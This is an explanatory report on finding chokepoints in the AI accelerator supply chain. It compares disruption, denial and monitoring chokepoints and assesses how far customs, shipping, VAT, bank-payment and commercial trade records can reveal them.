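# Finding chokepoints in the AI compute supply chain with firm-level trade records

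## AI chips, their supply chain and compute governance

Artificial intelligence systems need computing power, or compute, to learn and run. Most of it now comes from AI accelerators, which are chip packages, such as NVIDIA's GPUs or Google's TPUs, that do the arithmetic of neural networks far faster than ordinary processors. Making one takes firms in the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, Taiwan, South Korea and elsewhere. A few steps are chokepoints, where only one firm or one country can do the work at the quality and volume the industry wants. If a chokepoint fails, or if whoever controls it stops selling, the steps after it cannot continue for long.

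AI policy researchers and trade economists both have reason to look for chokepoints. The policy researchers ask where a government could monitor or limit the supply of compute. The economists have learned to use records of individual cross-border sales to infer which products and firms depend on which others. Their method looks well suited to the policy question, but whether it is depends a good deal on the hardware and on what an arrow in a trade map represents.

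### From raw materials to a data centre

NVIDIA's Rubin GPU, which was shipping in volume by the end of 2026, is a useful example of the AI chip supply chain. NVIDIA designs the chip, but outside suppliers carry out every phase of manufacture, a strategy its *Annual Review* (2026) describes as "fabless". The design work also depends on other companies' software, since nobody can lay out billions of transistors by hand. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026), which follows an accelerator along the whole chain, reports that this software comes mainly from Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens.

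The physical chain starts with materials, and Japan leads in several of them. Shin-Etsu and SUMCO are major makers of wafers, the polished silicon discs on which factories build chips. JSR, Tokyo Ohka Kogyo and Shin-Etsu are important makers of photoresist, the light-sensitive liquid that coats a wafer before printing. Marciniak, citing the OECD, reports that making a semiconductor can take more than a thousand process steps and as many as 500 specialised chemicals. China produces almost all of the world's primary gallium (Akimitsu 2026, in *Artificial Intelligence*), but the metal goes mostly into power and optical components and hardly at all into the processor's own silicon.

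The next step is lithography, which prints the circuit. A machine projects a pattern onto the photoresist, and the light changes the resist's chemistry. A developing fluid then washes away part of the resist, and the rest shields the surface while other machines etch or coat the bare areas. The factory repeats this for each layer. The finest layers require extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, sells machines that print with it. A plant also needs etching, deposition and inspection equipment from firms such as Applied Materials, Lam Research, Tokyo Electron and KLA. Marciniak points out that these suppliers complement one another, so access to one class of machine does not make up for the lack of another.

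TSMC, in Taiwan, owns most of the plants that make the most advanced processors. Samsung is the other foundry (a factory that makes chips to other firms' designs) on NVIDIA's list of suppliers. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026) cites a 2021 industry account in which a wafer took about 12 weeks to fabricate on average, and 14 to 20 weeks in advanced processes. Those times may have changed, but fabrication is slow enough that even a plant with idle machines could not relieve a sudden shortage within a month.

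AI accelerators carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips placed right beside the processor so that it spends less time waiting for data. SK hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States are the only three firms that make it. Each Rubin GPU uses eight stacks of the newest type, according to the Korean news report *엔비디아 베라 루빈 '폭풍 출하'…한국산 HBM4도 '불티'* (박, December 2026). NVIDIA sells the GPUs in racks of 72, so one rack needs 576 stacks. The company now ships more than a thousand racks a month, which would require about 576,000 stacks if all the racks were that size.

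Advanced packaging joins the processor and memory. TSMC also does most of this work, using a technique called CoWoS ("chip on wafer on substrate"). The processor and the memory stacks sit side by side on a thin intermediate layer with very dense wiring. That assembly goes onto a package substrate, a small multi-layered board that connects it to the rest of the machine. A mistake during packaging ruins several expensive chips at once. Substrates can also run short, and in November 2026 NVIDIA announced agreements with two makers, Kinsus and Samsung Electro-Mechanics, to support more capacity.

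Contract manufacturers, chiefly Taiwanese firms such as Hon Hai (Foxconn) and Wistron, then build the packages into servers and racks. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, find this stage much harder to trace than chip-making, because a rack contains thousands of cheaper components and assembly also takes place close to the data centres, in countries such as Mexico. Most of the racks go to cloud companies. Amazon, Microsoft and Google, all American, run the largest platforms and rent out computing by the hour. Even at this last step, a late delivery of switches, optical links or cooling gear can leave finished accelerators idle.

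NVIDIA reports that it has begun production in the United States, with TSMC making chips in Arizona, Amkor and SPIL doing advanced packaging, and Foxconn and Wistron assembling supercomputers in Texas. It still describes its supply chain as mainly concentrated in Asia. More important for mapping the supply chain, NVIDIA states in the same filing that it may buy memory and substrates directly but leaves the purchase of most raw materials to its suppliers. It therefore has no contract with many of the firms it depends on, and these sub-tier suppliers would not appear on its own list of suppliers.

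### Why hardware attracts governance

Compute governance means influencing AI development by monitoring, restricting or allocating compute, or the things that go into making it. Governments already do some of this when they pay for chip plants, give universities time on public supercomputers or control exports. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue that compute matters because the most capable models need a great deal of it and have tended to improve as developers use more. They argue that governing compute could let a government see who is developing advanced AI, influence who gets the means to do so, and act against those who break the rules. They also argue that four properties make compute easier to govern than the other ingredients of AI, which are data, algorithms and skilled people.

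Compute is *detectable* because training a leading model takes thousands of accelerators in large buildings that draw a lot of electricity. One example from 2024 is an Amazon cluster of 20,000 GPUs that drew more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling. NVIDIA now describes hundreds of thousands of GPUs working as one computer. Finding the building does not reveal what its machines are computing, and Sastry and colleagues concede that a determined government might put one underground.

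Compute is also *excludable*, meaning that whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, and two users cannot use the same capacity at the same moment. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm for free. The power to exclude lies with the chip's holder, which for most AI developers is a cloud company. A government that wants to exclude someone has to act before the chip is sold or go through its owner afterwards.

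Compute is *quantifiable* because one can count chips, and each has a known speed, memory capacity and rate of communication. Talent has no comparable unit. The number of chips is a less certain guide to danger, because better algorithms get more out of the same chips and some narrow but harmful systems need few of them.

The last property is the *concentrated supply chain* just described, in which a few firms dominate design, lithography and fabrication. New entrants face high barriers, and existing firms cannot expand quickly. EUV lithography, for example, took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Sastry and colleagues argue that this concentration supports the other three properties, because a product with few makers is easier to track and withhold. They also acknowledge that the concentration could change, and that restrictions give targeted countries a reason to build their own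 supply.

Most of this argument concerns finished accelerators, and it is weaker for earlier steps in the supply chain. A bottle of photoresist may be used to make phone chips or accelerators, and nobody can convert it into operations per second. EUV machines are large, rare and easy to count, but they print phone processors too. A step can therefore have a single supplier and still lack most of the properties that made compute attractive to regulators. This is one reason to be careful about treating the search for concentrated steps as a search for governable ones.

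### Nodes, arrows and linkages

To look for chokepoints systematically, analysts draw the supply chain as a network of nodes joined by arrows. In a product network, the nodes are products and each arrow runs from an input to something it helps make, such as from HBM to accelerators or from accelerators to servers. In a firm network, the nodes are companies and each arrow runs from a supplier to its customer, such as from ASML to TSMC. *Upstream* means against the arrows, towards the raw materials, and *downstream* means along them, towards the final user. Both terms are relative, so TSMC is downstream of ASML but upstream of NVIDIA.

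"Chain" is a slightly misleading word for the result. Processors and memory come from separate factories and are combined only at packaging, but both sets of factories buy tools from some of the same equipment makers. The network also has loops, because lithography machines contain chips. Anyone who maps it has to decide where it ends before computing anything, and the right boundary is not obvious. Brackett (2026), in *Supply chain*, a policy brief for the Atlantic Council, complains that the US government still has no standard definition of the AI supply chain, and warns that a broad definition dilutes priorities while a narrow one misses risks. A map that ends at the chip factory will not show a shortage of transformers for data centres, while one that includes the whole electricity industry may make the chip factory hard to notice.

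Arrows make it possible to distinguish a product's *backward linkages* from its *forward linkages*. The distinction goes back to the economist Albert Hirschman's *The Strategy of Economic Development* (1958). Hirschman wanted to know which industries a poor country should encourage first, and argued that some do more than others to bring about new industries. A new industry creates demand for its inputs, which is its backward linkage, and offers a product that others can build on, which is its forward linkage. Research on product networks now uses the terms more descriptively, so that backward linkages are a product's connections to the inputs used to make it and forward linkages are its connections to the goods it is used to make. For high-bandwidth memory, the backward linkages run to silicon wafers, photoresist, gases and factory equipment, and the forward linkage that matters here runs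 to AI accelerators.

A linkage shows that a firm uses an input, but not whether it could manage without it. A chip plant buys both photoresist and office furniture, and both purchases appear as arrows into the plant. The plant could replace its furniture supplier within a week, whereas replacing a photoresist may take months of trials, if an alternative exists. The arrows don't show this difference in substitutability, meaning how far and how soon users can replace an input or its supplier. Marciniak lists some of the information needed to assess it, including switching costs, the length of qualification periods, the size of inventories and the time it takes to build new capacity.

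It is tempting to let money stand in for this missing information, on the thought that firms spend most on what they need most. Akimitsu shows why that fails. Let *C* be the cost of making one unit of a product, *p* the price of an input and *x* the amount of it that each unit takes. The input's share of the cost is then

θ = *px* / *C*,

and for a firm that keeps its costs as low as it can, a 1 per cent rise in *p* raises *C* by about θ per cent. Suppose an input makes up a thousandth of a product's cost and its price goes up tenfold. Even if the manufacturer cannot economise on it at all, the product costs only 0.9 per cent more, which buyers would barely notice. But if the input disappears and has no substitute, the manufacturer makes nothing, whatever anyone is willing to pay. Akimitsu concludes that minerals such as gallium threaten AI hardware through loss of supply and hardly at all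 through price. For a network map the consequence is awkward, since the thickness of an arrow, if it stands for the value of sales, can be close to zero exactly where the danger is greatest.

### What input-output tables leave out

Economists mapped such networks with input-output tables long before they could see individual sales. Each table is a square grid with the same industries listed down the side and along the top. Each cell gives the value of what the row's industry sold to the column's industry over a year, so a column shows how much one industry bought from each of its suppliers, such as chemicals, electricity and transport. Further columns record final demand, the purchases of households, governments and investors. National statistical offices compile these tables, and international versions link them across countries.

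Dividing every cell by the total output of the buying industry gives a matrix *A* of input requirements per dollar of product. If *x* now stands for the list of all industries' outputs and *f* for final demand, then *x* = *Ax* + *f*, and therefore

*x* = (*I* − *A*)⁻¹*f* = (*I* + *A* + *A*² + *A*³ + …)*f*.

Here *I* is the identity matrix, which represents the final goods themselves. *A* adds the inputs to those goods, *A*² adds the inputs to those inputs, and so on upstream without end. Adding up an industry's column in the inverse matrix gives a standard measure of its backward linkages, both direct and indirect. The method has served economists well for decades, but its industry categories are too broad for AI hardware.

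International tables commonly group semiconductors with computers, telephones and watches in one industry, and lithography machines with machinery of all kinds in another. The most detailed American tables distinguish about 400 industries and list semiconductors separately, but they still put an AI accelerator in the same row as the chip in a washing machine. Carpinelli and colleagues had a similar problem with national accounts, because official statistics often covered only a broad "technology" sector and did not separate out AI. According to Marciniak, the OECD also warns that aggregate figures can hide higher concentration in particular products that have no substitute.

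Dividing the table into finer industries would not fully solve this problem. If chip-makers buy ten million dollars' worth of a chemical, the cell contains ten million whether one firm sold it or fifty did, so it can't be used to tell whether the chemical is a chokepoint. The table also assigns every firm in an industry the same average mix of inputs, so a plant that relies on one special resist looks the same as a plant that doesn't use it.

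Another gap, less often noticed, is that *A* leaves out purchases of long-lived machines. Standard input-output tables record these as investment, under final demand, rather than as inputs to what the factory makes. *A* therefore omits TSMC's purchase of an EUV machine from ASML, the most famous chokepoint, as well as a cloud company's purchase of a rack of accelerators. Adding up powers of *A* cannot recover the path from ASML to a data centre, however many are included.

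Trade records that identify the seller, the buyer and the product code for each sale can restore much of this detail. Researchers can use them to build a network in which a node can be a single supplier or a single kind of machine, then score each node by, for example, the number of products it feeds into or the number of paths that run through it. These scores describe patterns of buying and selling, but a government that wants to govern compute needs to find places where refusing or counting sales would change who can build advanced AI. A high-scoring node may be such a place, as ASML seems to be, but a widely used component with a dozen makers may score higher than a machine with only one. It is therefore unclear whether a high score shows where governance should act.

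## Deciding which kind of chokepoint to look for

People who search for chokepoints define them differently. *Deciphering the global production network from cross-border firm transactions* (O'Clery, Radcliffe-Brown and colleagues, 2025) uses the word for products that lie on many of the paths between other products, such as pumps, taps, blades and plastic packaging. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) uses it for places where a few organisations control a flow of assets or knowledge. Akimitsu looks for markets with very few sellers. Taps would probably meet only the first definition, because many firms make them.

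The right definition of a chokepoint depends on what it will be used for. A *disruption chokepoint* is a place where a failure would stop production, whatever the cause. A chip company worried about earthquakes would look for these. A *denial chokepoint* is a place where a government could withhold compute, or the means of making it, from someone in particular. An official drafting export controls needs this kind. A *monitoring chokepoint* is a place where a government could see who obtains compute, which is mostly what someone verifying a treaty on AI training needs.

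It is better to choose the kind of chokepoint before opening any data, because the choice affects what a node should be. A map of disruption should separate a firm's plants, because an earthquake strikes particular sites. A map of denial can merge all the firms in a country, because an export ban binds every one of them. For monitoring, a node should be whoever keeps the record of a sale or rental. Akimitsu's figures mix countries and firms. They use the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), the sum of squared market shares in per cent, which is 10,000 when there is a single supplier. Gallium production scores close to 9,800 and advanced packaging 8,100, but the gallium score is based on countries' shares and the packaging score on firms' shares. The gallium score therefore helps assess whether Beijing could withhold the metal, but not whether a fire at one refinery would matter.

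An analyst who sees the scores before deciding which kind of chokepoint to look for may also unintentionally choose the kind that makes the top of the ranking look sensible.

### The panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect

The theory behind denial and monitoring comes from political science. *Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) sets out to explain how some states came to coerce others through networks that private firms had built for efficiency. New members tend to connect to well-connected ones, and many services become more useful as more people use them. So over time much of the traffic passes through a few hubs, which individual firms find very hard to leave. The hubs are mostly in rich countries, above all the United States, and a state with legal or physical control over one can use it for denial or monitoring.

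A state that controls a hub can collect the information that passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the *panopticon effect*, after Jeremy Bentham's design for a building in which a few people can watch everyone else. It can also restrict or punish others' use of the hub, which they call the *chokepoint effect*. Threatening to do so may be enough, since Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence by the bargaining advantage an actor gains from its position in a network.

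A state that controls a hub also needs suitable laws and agencies to gain either effect. Farrell and Newman compare the internet with SWIFT, the messaging service that some 11,000 financial institutions used to arrange payments by 2016. When the United States and its allies agreed, they could make SWIFT hand over information and cut off a target. SWIFT is based in Belgium, but the European Union's financial regulation was too fragmented to control it unless all member states agreed on formal sanctions. On the internet, the United States had the panopticon effect without the chokepoint effect. It could compel American technology companies to produce records on foreigners, but it had no comparable way to make them shut other countries out, and several administrations thought an open internet served American interests.

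Denial corresponds to the chokepoint effect and monitoring to the panopticon effect. Disruption has no counterpart because the theory is about what states do on purpose. The theory also fits hardware less well than financial messaging in one respect. SWIFT carries messages all day, so losing access affects a bank at once, and anyone watching learns something from every payment. An ASML machine makes chips for years after it is sold, so a factory that is refused another one can keep running those it has. The sale record identifies the machine's first owner but doesn't show what happens to it afterwards.

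### What each target requires

Disruption and denial both require a good that users cannot do without, but denial requires it to have fewer suppliers. Suppose three firms each make a third of the world's supply of a component, and none has spare capacity. If one firm's only plant burns down, a third of the supply is gone and some buyers have to stop production. But a government that controls only that firm cannot reliably deny the component to anyone, because a buyer on its blacklist can outbid others for the remaining two-thirds.

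Fishman (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026) therefore argues that a country must hold a near monopoly to control a chokepoint. His examples are NVIDIA, with more than 85 per cent of the market for AI chips, and China, with roughly 90 per cent of rare-earth refining. Even those shares may not be enough against a buyer with modest needs, who could buy from the remaining suppliers. High-bandwidth memory resembles the three-firm example. Its HHI is high, at 4,174, but the makers are in South Korea and the United States. If either government acted alone, at least one maker could still sell, unless that government could also bind the other country's firms.

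Slow replacement matters for both disruption and denial. A disruption halts production when replacing the supplier takes longer than stocks last. A factory that holds three months' supply of a chemical and needs nine months to qualify another supplier loses six months of production. For denial, replacement has to take at least as long as the policy is supposed to work, which may be many years. Restrictions also speed up the search for substitutes. Monitoring depends less on replacement time, though buyers who dislike being watched may also look for another seller.

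Denial and monitoring require a government that has jurisdiction over the seller and is willing to use it, whereas an earthquake can disrupt supply without any government acting. A search for denial or monitoring chokepoints therefore also has to specify which government would act. In *The twilight of tech unilateralism* (2025), Farrell summarises his and Newman's argument that the United States has to adapt to a world in which other powers also have chokepoints. A list of denial chokepoints drawn up in Washington would therefore differ from one drawn up in Beijing, even if both used the same trade data.

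For monitoring, one must also be able to count the goods and learn something about AI from the count. A close tie to AI use matters for denial too, since a ban would otherwise also affect other industries. The American export controls of October 2022 tried to avoid this. Sastry and colleagues describe them as covering the AI chips used in data centres but not consumer devices such as gaming chips. That distinction has become harder to maintain as gaming chips have grown more powerful.

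Trade records are most useful for counting suppliers, at least where the product code is narrow enough to separate the good from similar ones. They are only weak evidence of indispensability, since they list office furniture in the same way as photoresist. The seller's address gives a first idea of jurisdiction. Recorded quantities help with counting the goods themselves, but the weight of a shipment of chips is a poor guide to their computing power. Sales to chip-makers show part of a good's tie to AI, but if a factory makes both AI chips and phone processors, the records don't show which of them the good is used for.

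Firm-level trade records mostly don't show how long it would take to replace a supplier or whether a government has the will to exploit a chokepoint. Sim, Smith and Kakkad (2026) rely on expert judgement in *Technological Chokepoints*, a framework from the Tony Blair Institute, because they think switching costs and the risk of coercion can't be meaningfully quantified in a stable or comparable way. That is fair about coercion but seems too pessimistic about switching, since a factory manager can say how many months it took to qualify the last supplier.

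### Gallium, EUV scanners, accelerators and steel

Gallium is a candidate for disruption, because data centres need components that contain it and a long interruption could hurt once stocks ran out. China is the dominant producer and could also withhold it. According to Sastry and colleagues, China had already responded to American chip controls by restricting raw materials for chip-making. But a gallium embargo would be a blunt way to deny anyone compute, because it would affect every industry that uses the metal. Gallium is useless for monitoring, because a government that knew the buyer of every kilogram would still not know who trains large AI models.

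EUV scanners work best as a denial chokepoint. ASML is the only seller, and Sim and colleagues report that it sells only about 40 of its most advanced systems a year, at prices that start around $220 million. They also explain that the Netherlands cannot use this position freely, because it coordinates its decisions with the United States, on which it relies for security, and because ASML has so few leading customers that losing a key market could, in the extreme, ruin the company. EUV works slowly as a disruption chokepoint. If ASML stopped deliveries tomorrow, chip factories could not expand, but they could keep printing chips for as long as they had parts and servicing. A register of scanners would identify who can make advanced chips, but the owner of a scanner is seldom the developer of an AI model.

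Finished accelerators are much closer to AI use, so a government can restrict their sale to particular buyers with less harm to other industries. Sastry and colleagues discuss an international registry of AI chips for monitoring. Because most developers rent their chips, the registry might show that a cloud company owns 100,000 accelerators without revealing who uses them. Renting also makes it harder to deny a developer compute, because a developer who cannot buy a chip may be able to rent one in another country. Sastry and colleagues therefore want cloud companies to verify their customers' identities and report large uses of compute.

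That would move the monitoring chokepoint from the chip seller to the cloud company. Customs records are of little help there, because a rental sends no goods across a border. Cen and colleagues use news reports, press releases and company blogs to trace links among some 9,700 organisations, including compute providers. They acknowledge that public documents leave out private deals, which may include some of the rentals regulators most want to know about.

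Ordinary steel is a useful check because it is prominent in the network but a poor chokepoint for AI. O'Clery and colleagues find that it lies on a very large number of paths and suggest that it might therefore be a critical good, noting that the United States protected its steel industry with steep tariffs in 2025. Server racks and data centre buildings contain steel, but it comes from many mills in many countries, so the failure of one mill would rarely stop a data centre, and no single government could keep an AI developer from buying it. An observer would also learn nothing about AI from steel sales. The tariffs may mean that Washington worries about disruption from losing its own mills, but they do not make steel something a government can withhold. Farrell and Newman leave most such goods out of their theory because a commodity with many suppliers and no need for network infrastructure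 offers no hub to control. A special grade of steel with only two makers could be a chokepoint.

### Whether the three coincide in practice

One could object that the choice matters less than it seems, because concentration produces all three kinds of chokepoint. If only one firm makes something, an accident there affects every buyer, a government has only one firm to instruct, and an inspector has only one set of books to read. Sastry and colleagues argue for governing compute partly because of this link. Leading-edge chip-making in Taiwan fits the pattern fairly well, and so did SWIFT.

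The objection is partly right about the middle of the supply chain, where single firms make specialised products, but it fails towards both ends. Gallium is about as concentrated as a market can be and has no value for monitoring. Cloud computing is probably the best place to see who uses compute, but its HHI in Akimitsu's data is only 1,410. That is equivalent to about seven firms of equal size and below the 1,800 at which American agencies call a market highly concentrated. Ranking the whole chain by concentration would put gallium near the top and the cloud near the bottom, roughly the reverse of what monitoring needs. Famous cases like ASML may also mislead, since they became famous partly because they meet so many of the requirements at once.

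Denial can even make monitoring harder. Farrell and Newman expect states that are coerced, or fear they will be, to isolate themselves from the network or build their own. They cite the US decision to cut the Chinese company ZTE off from its suppliers, which appears to have led Beijing to reconsider its reliance on foreign chips. A country that makes its own accelerators no longer appears in anyone else's sales records, so a government that wants to keep monitoring has a reason to refuse fewer sales. It should decide whether it cares more about denial or monitoring before it asks for a map of chokepoints.

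### A checklist of requirements

A high score on one requirement cannot make up for failing another. For example, a good with only one supplier is useless for monitoring if it has no connection to AI. An analyst should therefore check each requirement separately rather than add up the scores.

| Requirement | Disruption | Denial | Monitoring | Can trade records measure it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
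| Indispensability: users cannot do without the good | Essential | Essential | Needed only so far as users cannot get compute by another route | Partly, from who buys it |
| Few suppliers | Helpful; the test is whether the others can fill the gap | Essential; cooperating governments need a near monopoly | Helpful, since fewer firms have to report | Yes, if the product code is narrow |
| Slow replacement | Essential; slower than stocks run out | Essential; slower than the policy's intended life | Minor | Hardly |
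| A willing government with jurisdiction | Irrelevant to accidents | Essential | Essential | Location of the seller only |
| Goods that one can count | Unnecessary | Helpful for enforcement | Essential | Partly; weight and value are poor measures of compute |
| Close tie to AI use | Unnecessary, if AI hardware needs the good | Important, to spare other industries | Essential | Partly, up to the first shared factory or the cloud |

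## Getting the transaction records and checking their coverage

*Building an alliance to map global supply networks* (Pichler, Diem et al., 2023) estimates that the world has more than 300 million firms, with about 13 billion supply links between them. Nobody has a complete list of those links, so analysts rely on records made for other purposes, such as charging duty or loading a ship, and every kind of record leaves out some sales. These gaps probably matter more for AI hardware than for beer or furniture, because several of them affect the same few countries and the same kind of cargo.

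### Five kinds of record

A customs declaration is usually the most informative record of a cross-border sale. It lists the trader's name, the date, the countries of origin and destination, a value or weight, and the product's HS code, an international customs code whose first four digits give a broad heading and first six a finer one. Some declarations also identify the foreign firm, but others give only its country, so they don't show which two firms traded. Customs authorities often keep this data confidential, according to *Project Insight* (BIS, 2026), in which the Bank for International Settlements built a prototype supply-chain map for central banks. Declarations also exist only where goods cross a customs border. There is none when Zeiss sends optics from Germany to ASML in the Netherlands, because both countries are in the European Union's customs union.

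A bill of lading is a carrier's receipt for cargo. BIS obtained shipping data, mostly from such bills, through a vendor whose files cover about half of the world's container trade by volume between 2018 and 2024. Each row has the shipper, the consignee (the party due to receive the goods), the ports, the times of loading and arrival, the weight, a product code and a dollar value. These records are less reliable than customs declarations because the vendor estimates the value from price indices and, where the paperwork has no HS code, software infers one from the description of the goods. The shipper and consignee also may not be the seller and buyer, since transport intermediaries such as freight forwarders accounted for about 36 per cent of the value shipped.

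Value-added tax (VAT) records are better for domestic trade. Some tax offices require firms to report their sales to each business customer, and Pichler and colleagues consider these records the most complete information that exists on supply networks. Researchers have used them to map nearly all domestic trade between firms in Belgium, Chile, Hungary and several other countries. Each row typically gives the seller's and buyer's tax numbers and an amount, but seldom the product. *Understanding supply chains in OECD countries from VAT transaction data* (Green, Palmou and Tsoref, 2025) compares reporting rules and lists product information only for Costa Rica and, in part, Colombia. Small sales may also be missing. The median firm has 25 suppliers in Croatia's records and 2 in Estonia's, perhaps partly because Estonia leaves out trade below €1,000 a month and Croatia has no minimum.

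The larger problem for a global map is that VAT records often reduce foreign trade to a single total or give foreign firms untraceable identifiers. Green and colleagues estimate that manufacturers in Croatia buy 50 per cent of their inputs abroad and those in Estonia 45 per cent, so the records don't show about half of their supply chain. Tax offices also tightly restrict access to these files. The Dutch and Canadian statistics agencies have tested a secure way of linking theirs, but so far only with mock data. The United States has no VAT, so it has no such records to link.

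Bank payments have a broader scope because they cover services as well as goods. In *Multi-scale reconstruction of large supply networks*, Ialongo, Bangma and colleagues (2024) used 2022 payments between business clients of two Dutch banks, ABN AMRO and ING. They reversed the direction of each payment link so that it ran from seller to buyer. The data had no product details, so they used the seller's industry code instead. In such data, a payment to ASML looks like a machinery purchase whether it was for a scanner or a service visit. Because the data were confidential, the banks did not show them to each other. The researchers ran the same analysis at each bank and shared only the resulting figures.

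Finally, companies disclose some of their suppliers and customers to investors. American listed companies, for example, have to disclose customers that account for 10 per cent or more of their sales. FactSet, a financial data company, combines such disclosures with press releases, company websites and some shipping records, and sells access to the data. *Where is the chokepoint?* (Inomata, Hisamitsu and colleagues, 2026) reports that FactSet's data covered 617,245 firms and more than 2.3 million relationships in October 2025. Each row lists two firms and classes one as the other's supplier, customer, partner or competitor, with keywords describing the relationship, such as the supply of Xbox processors.

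FactSet fills gaps in a company's disclosures by checking what other companies disclose. Walmart disclosed only 11 suppliers in 2016, but FactSet found another 415 that had named Walmart as a customer. This method also picks up some unlisted firms, though a small chemical maker will be missing if no listed company mentions it. Coverage leans towards the United States, with about 186,000 firms, compared with 21,813 in Japan and 15,426 in South Korea. Inomata and colleagues give counts for ten economies, but Taiwan is not one of them.

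FactSet mostly lacks data on how much firms trade with each other, so Inomata and colleagues had to estimate the strength of each link from input-output tables. Where a firm had several suppliers in the same industry and country, they divided the weight equally among them. A chip plant's main supplier of a gas and its emergency backup then look equally important, which is a serious defect in a search for chokepoints.

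Pichler and colleagues propose joining these sources. Each country would collect VAT records of individual transactions, the European Union would merge its members' records and add customs data, and international organisations would set common standards. They estimate that the resulting European map, with links to outside partners, would cover almost 40 per cent of global trade. But they don't expect regions with strained relations to share sensitive data in the foreseeable future. That rules out a map shared between China and the United States, where it would be most useful because of chip controls.

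### The British government's data

O'Clery and colleagues used data that the British government had already licensed. Its Global Supply Chain Intelligence Programme (GSCIP) obtained the data from a commercial provider, which had combined customs, shipping and company records and used AI tools to match firms' names. GSCIP then added information about ownership, industry and sanctions.

The data covers about 20 million firms and 1 billion transactions from January 2021 to December 2023. Combining repeated sales between the same two firms leaves 47 million pairs of firms. The paper's supplement also gives 47 million as the number of firms, but that must be an error, because its separate counts add up to about 20.5 million. Each row has a detailed product code, a date, the countries of origin and destination, and a value, a weight or both.

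GSCIP therefore has about 20 times as many links as FactSet, and its links include products and quantities. Its 47 million links are still less than half a per cent of the 13 billion total, although that total includes domestic links, which GSCIP isn't meant to cover. In the data, 63 per cent of firms have only one trading partner.

O'Clery and colleagues pool all three years because the supplier advised them that these were the most complete, so the data mixes trade from before and after the American export controls of October 2022. It also ends before NVIDIA's Rubin GPU and its memory were on sale. Nobody outside the programme can update the data or repeat the analysis, because the licence bars other researchers from using the records.

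### Firms that sell but never seem to buy

Learning what a product is made from requires records of the same firm buying inputs and selling output. In GSCIP, about 8.9 million firms only export, 9.8 million only import, and 1.8 million, or 9 per cent, do both. O'Clery and colleagues build their product network from the firms that do both.

The core is thinnest in the countries that matter most for chips. In the data, 81.1 per cent of Taiwanese firms appear only as exporters, as do 72.8 per cent of Japanese firms, 70.6 per cent of South Korean firms and 90.1 per cent of Chinese firms. Some of these firms may buy everything at home, but advanced chip-making depends on foreign machines and materials, so a chip-maker with no recorded foreign purchases almost certainly has missing records.

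The likely cause is how the provider assembled the data. It has customs records from a set of "primary" countries, and firms elsewhere appear only when they trade with a firm in one of those. Suppose Vietnam is a primary country and Taiwan and Japan are not. When a Taiwanese chip-maker sells to a Vietnamese factory, Vietnam's import records capture the sale. When the same chip-maker buys photoresist from Japan, the purchase is missing because the data include neither country's customs records. The same is true of all trade between two non-primary countries, which for AI hardware could include Japanese materials, Dutch machines and Korean memory shipped to Taiwan. O'Clery and colleagues keep the list of primary countries secret, so an outsider can't tell which of these flows are missing.

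This can distort an inferred list of inputs. Suppose ten firms make a certain chip, and all of them need a special gas. Eight are in Taiwan and have no recorded purchases, so the list is based only on the other two. If those two make an older version of the chip with a different gas, the map will show the wrong input, with no sign of the error. Firms that both import and export are most common in Vietnam (21 per cent), Turkey (18), the United Kingdom (17), and India and Germany (16 each). Germany does make chips, but mainly for cars and industry, and Vietnam mostly assembles and tests them, so neither country's firms are a good stand-in for a TSMC plant that prints the finest layers.

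O'Clery and colleagues acknowledge that coverage is uneven but consider this less of a problem for mapping products than for analyzing particular countries or firms. That is reasonable for washing machines, which many countries make in much the same way, so a Turkish factory's purchases are a fair guide to a Korean one's. The argument does not hold when one or two countries make nearly all of a product and the data lack their purchases. This matters for finding chokepoints, because they occur in products whose production is concentrated.

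The percentages are shares of firms, not of trade. TSMC could easily be among the minority of Taiwanese firms with recorded purchases, and as by far the largest chip-maker there, it would matter more than thousands of small exporters. But one recorded purchase is enough to put a firm in the core. If the data included only a twentieth of TSMC's purchases, TSMC would still count as a firm that both buys and sells, and its list of inputs would look complete.

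### Air freight and withheld names

Trade records are generally secret, but American shipping manifests are partly public. The federal rule on them, *Information on vessel manifests and summary statistical reports* (eCFR), lets anyone buy a CD-ROM of the latest day's entries. Each entry has 22 fields, including the ship, the ports, the weight, a description of the goods, and the names and addresses of the shipper and consignee. The entries don't include an HS code or value, so an analyst has to work out from a few words of description whether a crate holds processors or power supplies.

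The rule covers only cargo that arrives by ship. Customs also requires details of air cargo before an aircraft lands, under *Electronic information for air cargo required in advance of arrival* (eCFR), but does not publish them. The Code of Federal Regulations (2012) exempts advance data on air, rail and truck cargo from disclosure unless someone makes a specific request and the data's owner agrees in writing. FindLaw's version, current to January 2025, has the same exemption. Data companies argued that a 1930 tariff law also makes aircraft manifests public, but a federal appeals court rejected the claim in *Panjiva, Inc. v. United States Customs and Border Protection* (Justia, 2020).

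Congress could still open these records. FDD (2026), a Washington think tank, reported in August that a bipartisan Senate bill would extend the disclosure rule for ships to other kinds of transport. The *Manifest Modernization Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) has a similar aim. In one case FDD describes, investigators used manifests to trace $14.4 million of American aircraft parts to sanctioned Russian airlines. The parts had gone by sea, and investigators would have had almost nothing to trace if they had gone by air.

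This is a very large gap for compute. Chips are light and valuable, so they usually travel by air, and racks assembled in Mexico can cross the border by truck. Public manifests therefore miss most of the accelerators entering the United States, though they may contain a good deal of data on heavier freight such as cooling equipment and transformers. An analyst who relied on them could wrongly conclude that data centres depend mainly on goods shipped by sea.

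Importers can also have their names and addresses removed from public records by sending customs a certification that requests confidential treatment. They can request the same for their suppliers, and they don't have to show that disclosure would harm them. The certification lasts two years and is renewable. A cloud company could use this to keep its purchases out of public view even if they came by ship, and the companies with the most to hide from competitors are presumably the most eager to do so.

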